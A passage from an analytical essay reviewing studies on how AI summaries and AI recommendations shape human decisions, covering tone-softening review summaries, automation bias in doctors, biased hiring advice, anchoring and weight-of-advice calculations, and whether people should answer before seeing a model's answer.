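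Adding an AI label had a larger effect than leaving out the weaknesses. The label raised appointments and cut purchases nearly in half when the summary was balanced. When the summary gave only strengths, the label lowered appointments to about the level without any summary and hardly changed purchases. Choi and colleagues think that people assume an AI has processed all the reviews, which makes the strengths and weaknesses more believable. The strengths would then persuade people to enquire, and the weaknesses would put them off when they have to pay. This would explain why the label hardly affected purchases when the summary had no weaknesses. It doesn't explain why appointments fell in that case, since more believable strengths should have raised them. The trial also measured only what people did, not what they believed about the label.

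AI-generated summaries of customer reviews seem to have increased sales on Amazon. In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang tracked 3,781 products for 13 months around August 2023, when Amazon introduced the summaries. In a difference-in-differences analysis, sales of products that received a summary rose by about 16 percent relative to those that didn't. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and clicks on the product pages, which people make before seeing a summary, did not change.

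But Amazon decided which products received summaries. It also doesn't publish sales, so Wang and Wang estimated them from each product's sales rank, which only shows how a product sells relative to others. If summaries led people to buy one kettle instead of another, the first would rise in rank even though Amazon sold no more kettles. The study also doesn't show that the summaries were too positive, since an accurate summary could also raise sales by saving shoppers time.

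A second study presented to the FTC, *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), measured tone but had no data on bookings. It compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a tone scale from −1 to 1, the summaries scored 0.94 on average and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the gap. It adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total to fit between −1 and 1, so a text with plenty of praise scores close to 1 despite a complaint or two. If 85 percent of a hotel's reviews score 1 and the other 15 percent score −1, the reviews average 0.70, but a fair summary that is mostly praise could score 0.9. The scoring method doesn't easily explain why the gap was widest for poorly rated hotels, where a fair summary would contain more complaints,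 so that pattern is better evidence of softening than the average gap is.

Selection can also go wrong when a model chooses themes by how many reviews share them. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) argues that this happens on Amazon, because the summariser looks for common themes and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. If twenty fake reviews all praise "premium quality" and twenty real customers each describe a different fault, the summariser may pick up only the praise as a theme.

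The Princeton thesis *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce* (Zhang, 2026) found less benefit than retailers advertise. In its controlled experiment, summaries did not significantly improve people's price estimates or save them time. People who felt positive about AI made fewer simulated purchases when they saw summaries. Together, these results don't support a single figure for how much summaries increase sales. The effect depends on the price, the other information on the page and whether the summary mentions weaknesses.

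### News, search results and research

Summaries of news can make a partisan article look moderate. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to summarise political articles either faithfully or with a left, right or centrist slant. The summaries tended towards the centre. This resembles the shift of reviews towards neutral, and the models are much newer than most of those Alessa and colleagues tested. But one fixed evaluator scored all the summaries, and the nine models rated the original articles as more centrist than their labels. If the evaluator had the same bias, the summaries may have been less moderate than they seemed.

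A moderate summary can mislead a reader who wants to know what an outlet or a group thinks, even if it sounds fair. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions made polarised threads look balanced. For example, a summary can reduce two camps that reject each other's views to "users expressed a range of opinions". But summarisers don't always tone down the source, because a slanted headline can shift a model's judgement of a story, as *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found with Chinese news.

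Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary above their search results are less likely to click on a link. In an online experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people who searched through a language model finished faster and were more satisfied than people who used ordinary search. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Ordinary search shows several sources, so people may notice that a wrong one conflicts with a right one, but a single answer doesn't give them that chance.

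Leaving a few words out of a research summary can turn a narrow finding into a general one. "The drug reduced pain in 40 men over two weeks" might become "The drug reduces pain". The shorter sentence omits the number of patients, their sex and the length of the trial, so a doctor reading it would not know that the trial included no women. The change to the present tense also makes it a claim about everyone. Medical summaries can also add false statements, as the model's accounts of hospital stays did.

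### Fixing the summariser

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to make models more faithful, 15 of them for summaries. The table gives the results of five for Llama-3-8B on product reviews. Coverage is the average similarity between the summary and the three parts of the review.

| Method | Coverage | Primacy score | Tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, at equal length, then combine | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
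| Adjust the randomness of word choice to keep it steady | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences before summarising | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Ask the model to be unbiased and keep the tone | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Summarising each third of a text separately improved coverage most but didn't make it more even, because the summaries became more similar to the beginning as well as the middle. On reviews it also cut Phi-3's rate of tone changes from 34.5 to 22.6 percent, but on news it raised the rate for all three models tested. Making negative words less likely gave the lowest rate of tone changes for Llama-3-8B, but the improvement of 0.9 points could easily be chance with 1,000 reviews. The method is also risky for shoppers because it makes the model less likely to report real faults.

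Across three models and two kinds of text, the 15 methods gave a worse primacy score than no intervention in 89 of 90 results. Such different methods are unlikely to have all caused the same problem. Something else, such as the length of the summaries, may have differed from the original runs. If so, the table is weak evidence about which method reduces the emphasis on the opening.

### When the alternative is reading nothing

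Defenders of summaries can reply that a summary should be compared with what people would otherwise have read, since few would read all the originals. A shopper who skips all 500 reviews of a kettle learns less than one who reads an imperfect summary of them. A shopper who reads only the first four also sees a selection, because the shop's ranking determines which reviews come first. By this standard, summaries that get the tone right three times in four may be an improvement.

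The reply is strongest for popular products with many genuine reviews, where a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for a hotel with twelve reviews, because a guest could read them all in a few minutes, and TripAdvisor's summaries for hotels with few reviews were among those that departed furthest from what guests wrote. The reply also depends on summaries not changing how much people read. If someone would have read four reviews but stops at the summary, they miss the information that participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment used to correct a misleading first impression.

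Saving time hardly justifies leaving something out of a summary of a single email. A project manager could read a client's three questions in less than a minute, so a summary that drops the one about the invoice saves only a few seconds.

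## Judgements made after seeing the model's answer

People also ask models to draw conclusions that a summary would leave to the reader. A doctor asks for a diagnosis, a recruiter for a shortlist, and a researcher for the category that fits a quotation. These people can still disagree with the answer, and organisations often rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.

In most experiments, people move their answers towards the model's. This counts as anchoring, but people also do it when they take good advice. Whether the movement is a bias depends on how good the advice was and on what people had reason to believe about it.

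### Five reviewers who all saw the same suggestion

Social scientists often sort interview quotations into themes, and some now have a model propose the themes for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this practice, with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people separately labelled each quotation, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels listed as suggested tags, listed the same way but marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

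The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Researchers use a majority of five because the other four people will usually outvote one person's mistake. This works only if the five make their mistakes independently. Here they all saw the same suggestion from GPT-4, so a mistake in it could influence all of them, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look reliable.

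GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers took about 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they scored no higher on test questions that the researchers had hidden among the others.

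The change in labels could alter a study's findings. Without suggestions, a majority found only 4 quotations in which people based their vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's list, a majority found 19, which made data one of the more common personal motives. A health department might conclude from the second count that it should publish more statistics.

The suggestions also made the models look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's list. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A team that used labels made with suggestions to decide whether a model could work unsupervised would partly be comparing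 the model with itself.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, the workers were not experts, and their agreement was only poor to moderate when they worked alone. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that tired workers had missed. To find out whether people adopt a model's mistakes, researchers need questions with better and worse answers.

### Doctors who received deliberate errors

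*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

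Graders, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, marked the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed set.

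These averages cover all six cases, three of which had no inserted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. That is a large effect, given that the doctors were free to ignore the advice and only about 70 percent of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The researchers call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking that would have revealed its errors. But *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, confirms that both groups had ChatGPT-4o, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Suppose doctors score 85 on a case with good advice and 57 with flawed advice. If they would have scored 75 alone, the flawed advice lowered their score by 18 points. If they would have scored 57 alone, the flawed advice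 did not lower their score, and the whole gap exists because good advice raised the other group's score.

Any doctor who gave ChatGPT some weight would also tend to do worse with the flawed set, however sensible that weight was. The trial therefore shows that training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show how much of their trust was excessive. (A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy.)

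### Shortlists that favour one group

In hiring, a model's advice can be biased even when the person has no strong view. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 shortlisting tasks for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each task, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Names and club memberships indicated the applicants' race, and a separate panel had rated the work histories as similar in quality.

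The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. In the moderate versions, the recommendations favoured white applicants as often as real language models had in a test, or favoured non-white applicants to the same degree. In the severe versions, the recommended applicants from the two groups being compared were either all white or all non-white.

Participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations were biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 percent of the time. This happened whether the AI favoured white or non-white applicants, so participants weren't simply using it to justify a preference they already had. Some followed the recommendations despite thinking poorly of them.

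An individual participant may have had a decent reason to follow the AI's biased recommendations. When two résumés look equally good, even a weak hint is enough to decide between them, and following it does no harm if the AI has noticed something real. Each participant also saw only two sets of biased recommendations, which left little chance to detect a pattern. That excuse is weaker when the bias was severe, because the pattern was visible within a single list.

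It makes no difference to the rejected applicants whether the recruiter reasoned well. An employer with a thousand careful recruiters could still discriminate on a large scale if they all used the same biased model. The experiment is strong evidence that human review doesn't remove a model's bias, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers were irrational.

### An adviser with a false reputation

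*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides part of the case for calling such reliance anchoring bias. The researchers asked online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers also saw the prediction of a simple statistical model, not a language model. The researchers told them that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice questions on which that was true.

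In the main task of Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people saw an AI's prediction with each question and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The predictions were right 58.3 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The researchers conclude that people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it.

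This seems to conflict with Röseler and colleagues' four studies, in which time pressure made no difference to anchoring. But the 25-second result is fragile, since Collins notes that it is barely significant and was not preregistered. He also points out that disagreeing with the AI's answer is not the same as adjusting from it. People may accept the answer unless they find a clear reason against it, and they are more likely to find one when they have 25 seconds.

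The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI with 60 percent accuracy. Participants could see ten facts, three of which the AI lacked, so they sometimes had good reason to overrule it. On questions where the AI was both wrong and unsure, people who worked alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer were right between 36 and 44 percent of the time. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this drop to anchoring.

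Collins objects that the participants were acting on what the experimenters had told them. The practice round also supported what they were told. An adviser with 60 percent accuracy would get 13 or more of 15 questions right less than 3 percent of the time, so a participant who saw such a record had good reason to think the adviser was much more accurate than that. Using information that looks reliable isn't a bias, even if the information turns out to be false and leads to a worse decision.

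The AI also improved participants' accuracy where it was right. Overall accuracy was 61.9 percent for people alone and between 61 and 61.9 percent for the groups with the AI, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A test that includes only questions the AI got wrong will always make reliance look harmful.

### How often the adviser is right in a disagreement

A short calculation shows what a sensible participant should have done. Suppose a person is right on 60 percent of yes/no questions and believes an adviser is right on 85 percent. Suppose their errors are also independent, so a question one gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other.

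When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. This can happen in two ways:

adviser right and person wrong = 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34

person right and adviser wrong = 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

They therefore disagree on 43 percent of questions, and the adviser is right in 0.34 / 0.43, or about 79 percent, of those disagreements, so the person should usually switch. If the adviser's accuracy is really 60 percent, both products are 0.24 and the adviser is right in only half of the disagreements, so switching gains nothing on average.

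| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 93% |

People and models often find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In the second experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers agreed with them 62.3 percent of the time, when independent errors would have produced about 52 percent. A more general formula allows for this. If a is the adviser's accuracy, h the person's accuracy and d the share of questions on which they disagree, then:

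chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement = 1/2 + (a − h) / (2d)

If two advisers are 85 and 60 percent accurate and disagree on 43 percent of questions, the more accurate one again has a 79 percent chance of being right when they disagree. If shared errors reduce disagreement to 35 percent of questions, that chance rises to 86 percent. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate adviser when the two differ, although they also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If both advisers are equally accurate, the chance stays at one half however much their errors overlap.

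The 60 percent is an average, and people are surer of some answers than others. Someone with good grounds to be 90 percent sure of an answer should keep it even when the 85 percent adviser disagrees, because the adviser then has only about a 39 percent chance of being right (0.085 / 0.22). A person who relies on the adviser sensibly will therefore switch answers in most disagreements but keep their own in a few.

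By this standard, the participants didn't trust the AI blindly. If they had switched to its answer in every disagreement, they would have repeated all of its errors, but in the low-confidence cases they still answered correctly 36 to 44 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. They relied on it too much if the researcher uses its real accuracy of 60 percent, but may have relied on it too little if the researcher uses 85 percent.

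Rastogi and colleagues' mathematical model of bias has the same problem. In the model, a person raises the odds from the AI's answer to a power β, then combines them with the odds from the student's details. A β of 1 is correct use, and a β above 1 is anchoring bias. The stated accuracy of 85 percent corresponds to odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7, and the true accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to odds of 1.5. Someone who treats the AI's answer as having odds of 5.7 has a β of 1 if they believe the stated accuracy, but a β of about 4.3 if they know the true one. The experiments recorded only how often people agreed with the AI, which can't distinguish anchoring bias from belief in the stated accuracy.

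Collins's objection removes one piece of evidence for anchoring bias but doesn't prove that people weigh advice well. It is also less persuasive outside the laboratory, where people seldom know how accurate a model is on their particular task. They may judge accuracy by how fluent and confident the answer sounds, though wrong answers can sound as good as right ones.

### Pathologists who met the AI halfway

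For numerical estimates, there is a similar standard. If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate average gives the adviser this weight:

best weight on the advice = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the adviser's answer is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large, because variance is the square of the typical error. The best weight is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

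Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight 28 pathology professionals gave to an AI's estimates. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. They assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a program that detects and counts cells, so the results may not fully apply to language models, whose answers come with persuasive text.

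Participants put an average weight of 0.51 on the AI. Some were more accurate than the AI and others less, so a weight near one half looks about right for the group. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Time pressure raised the weight participants gave the AI's answer from 0.48 to 0.54, which the researchers see as stronger anchoring. But people who have only ten seconds make larger errors on their own, so they should rely on the AI more. If the AI was as accurate as the participants were without a countdown, the increase in their errors from 13.6 to 15.3 points would raise the best weight from 0.50 to about 0.56. The observed change is almost the same size. Greater reliance under time pressure therefore isn't by itself evidence of bias, though this doesn't prove that the participants made this calculation.

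The figure of 0.51 is also less certain than it looks. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If a person lowers their estimate from 40 to 34 after seeing advice of 70, the ordinary weight is −0.2, but this version gives 6 / (36 + 6), or about 0.14. People who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, often give different answers even without advice, and the formula counts every such change as reliance.

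In a separate statistical analysis that accounted for direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the person's first estimate 0.55. This is better evidence, but a second look at an image can also bring someone closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI, even if the AI doesn't influence them. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the movement came from the second look.

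The experiment also recorded harmful changes. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, participants moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. These new errors are compatible with the fall in average error, because the count includes a harmful change from 26 to 24 percent but not an improvement from 60 to 45. But the smaller change may matter more for a patient near the threshold.

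### How to distinguish bias from sensible reliance

The clearest test of bias uses a number that is obviously irrelevant to the decision, because any movement towards it is a mistake. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence. Their sentences moved towards the number they threw.

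Researchers could adapt this for AI by showing people the same figure with different descriptions of its source. In his tests of language models, Jhang also presented his random anchors as figures from a reliable reference source, then subtracted the anchoring index for the random version from the index for the reliable one. If people had an index of 0.5 when they were told a figure came from an AI and 0.3 when they were told it came from a random-number generator, more than half of the AI's apparent influence would not depend on trust in the AI. If the second index was close to 0, nearly all of the influence would depend on what people believed about the source.

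Researchers can also tell participants the adviser's true accuracy, let them check it against correct answers, and reward them for being right. They can then compare how often participants switch to the adviser's answer with the calculated rate for disagreements. If participants know that the adviser is no more accurate than they are but still switch in most disagreements, overestimating its accuracy can't be the reason.

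It also helps to give people both right and wrong advice and measure how far they move towards each. Some movement towards wrong advice is unavoidable, because people who could always recognise it would not need an adviser. Equal movement towards both is the warning sign if people know enough to tell them apart. The pathology professionals moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own first estimate, but they moved less than when it was better, so they could evidently recognise some of the bad advice.

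This comparison needs a group without AI to show what people can work out alone. In the second student experiment, people working alone correctly answered about half of the questions that the AI got wrong. The Pakistani trial had no such group and did not tell the doctors how often the recommendations were wrong. Trials that vary whether the person or the model answers first provide a similar check on what the person already knows.

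### When people ignore good advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so when the AI was better, people would have done better on average by always accepting its output.

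One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Overall, people's changes to the AI's answers about hotel reviews led to 4 fewer correct answers in every 100, while their changes to its answers about birds led to 17 more. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100, so people must have corrected well over half of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

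Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a strict test, because nobody knows for certain in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Most of the experiments also used older kinds of AI, but the same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

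Doctors can also under-use a language model. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors who could use the model gained little from it. This is consistent with the Pakistani trial, because doctors who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones can follow some wrong ones and reject many right ones.

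Collins therefore thinks that people usually anchor on AI too weakly. He reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could use a statistical model's forecasts and, in some groups, change them. Among those who chose to use the model, people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the model alone. People who could change ten of the forecasts as they liked made them less accurate.

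His conclusion fits tasks where the AI is clearly better than the person, and these will become more common as models improve. It fits less well where the person has information the model lacks, such as how a patient looked or why a client is angry. It also doesn't help with subjective labels or biased shortlists, where nobody can score the model against an agreed answer.

The two problems are hard to fix together. Collins notes that in the second student experiment, the groups that followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers also followed fewer of its right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A general warning not to trust AI could easily have the same effect. People gain from disagreeing with a model only if they can tell which of its answers to doubt.

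## Whether the person or the model answers first

People can find out which of a model's answers to doubt by answering the question themselves before looking. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the person has a reason to check. If anchoring explains much of people's deference to AI, people who commit to an answer first should catch more of the model's errors, because they formed their view without an anchor.

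Answering first also has a likely drawback, because a person's own answer can act as an anchor. Someone who has committed to a mistake may defend it even when the model is right. Whether the person should go first therefore depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

### How well a first answer survives

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, and its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases but contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other judged it afterwards.

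In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had. In the first two cases, where the AI was right, 35.1 percent judged both correctly before seeing its rating, compared with 63.2 percent afterwards.

These figures show how much the AI influenced people, but not whether the order matters, because only one group had seen the AI's rating. Testing the effect of order requires comparing the groups after both have seen it. Among the people who judged first, the share with a correct answer fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent after they saw the wrong rating. In the other group, 34.2 percent were correct when they confirmed or changed the AI's rating. With 150 participants, this 9-point gap between the groups could be chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up with the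 AI's rating, while 32 settled on "medium".

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that people were much better protected against misleading advice when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. The participants were trainee teachers at a Chinese university, and the main analysis included 148 who used AI recommendations. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

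Half of the recommendations were misleading. On those, teachers who had answered first chose the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for teachers who saw the recommendation first. Teachers who had answered first copied the misleading plan and reason in full 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the other group. Another group worked without AI and did about as well as the teachers who answered first and then saw a misleading recommendation.

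The expected loss of accuracy from answering first did not clearly appear. When the recommendation was right, 65.2 percent of answers were correct in the group that answered first and 66.2 percent in the other group. Teachers who answered first rejected right advice in about a third of cases, but so did teachers who had no earlier answer to defend. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3, so a substantial loss remains possible.

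Yan's averages give a rough idea of when answering first is worthwhile:

net gain in points = 16.2 × share of wrong advice − 1.0 × share of right advice

Having the person answer first gains 7.6 points when half of the advice is wrong, as in the experiment. The gain falls to about 2 points when the model is right 83 percent of the time, and disappears at 94 percent. If the true loss when the model is right is 12 points instead of 1, answering first helps only when the model is right less than about 57 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people treat advice the same way however often it is wrong, but people who rarely see an error may check less.

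### Skin images and persuasive explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied whether the person or the AI answered first and what kind of explanation came with the AI's answer. In the study, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 images. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI.

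The lay people had to say whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier built for the study classified 10 of the 12 images correctly. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation by the language model GPT-4V, which received the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and wrote reasons for it.

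| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations still helped on average, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points with explanations and by 4.8 points without them. But a missed melanoma counts the same as a false alarm in this average, although the two are not equally bad for a patient.

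In one case the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, with the explanation that its two halves did not match. The mole was asymmetrical, but that was not enough to show that it was cancer. A lay person who reads the explanation before studying the image may look for the asymmetry, find it, and take it as evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in an image without a list of options. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' training, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence that physicians can resist a persuasive wrong answer. The doctors in Pakistan who received deliberately flawed advice started from a much higher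 accuracy and did worse with that advice.

The researchers had some participants answer before seeing the AI and then revise. The others answered with the AI on the screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups for either lay people or physicians.

The researchers found signs of more deference when the AI answered first. They called participants deferential if those participants were right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among physicians who read the language model's explanations, the share rose by 19 points. That is about four people, since the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions with about 19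 in each.

The measure also doesn't separate physicians who deferred to the AI from those who found the images difficult. A physician who is right 11.5 percent of the time would miss two images in a row about 78 percent of the time even with no influence from the AI. This affects both orders alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the measure a poor guide to how many physicians were following the AI.

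Despite the equal accuracy, the researchers recommend that users give a diagnosis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). The equal averages don't rule out a benefit from answering first, because the AI gave only 2 wrong answers in 12. Even a 10-point improvement in accuracy where the AI was wrong would raise overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

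### When the model anchors on the clinician

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Clinicians in the AI-first group pasted a written case into the model and read its five most likely diagnoses before answering. Clinicians in the other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing its conclusions with theirs.

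Clinicians scored 85 percent on average when the AI answered first and 82 percent when they answered first. The 75 percent baseline is the second group's average before they saw the AI's answers, so that group improved by about 7 points. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points.

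The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on "clinically actionable" decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, from a simpler test than the one used for the overall score, which allowed for differences between clinicians and cases. If the advantage is real, it fits the expectation that answering before seeing the model's answer would lower clinicians' scores. The model scored 87 percent alone, so clinicians usually had more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

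The model may also have been less useful when it answered second because the clinicians' answers influenced its own. The facilitator of the sessions noticed that the model's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the clinicians had just written. The researchers took 29 cases from each group, matched to cover the same two patients, and checked how often all three of a clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list.

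When the clinician went first, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48 percent of cases. For the AI-first group, the researchers compared the model's lists with diagnoses by clinicians from the other group, whose answers the model had never seen. These overlapped completely in 3 percent of cases, or one case in 29. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52 percent of cases when the clinician went first and 24 percent in the AI-first comparison.

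The clinicians' answers seem to have anchored the model, much as a user's suggested price did in the T-shirt experiment. The model had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's input, but that input was already in the prompt. A list of five diagnoses that repeats the clinician's three has room for only two new ones.

The researchers planned this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and it covers only two patients. Another language model judged whether two diagnoses matched. The model might also include a clinician's diagnosis in its list in order to argue against it, so listing a diagnosis isn't the same as endorsing it. The gap between 48 and 3 percent is too large to dismiss as chance, but it could be quite different for other cases.

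### With ten minutes or thirty

Many tasks have no single right answer, and people need time to form a view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had polluted the water and was offering to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

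Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o in the first third of that time, some in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and remarks on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
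|---|---|---|
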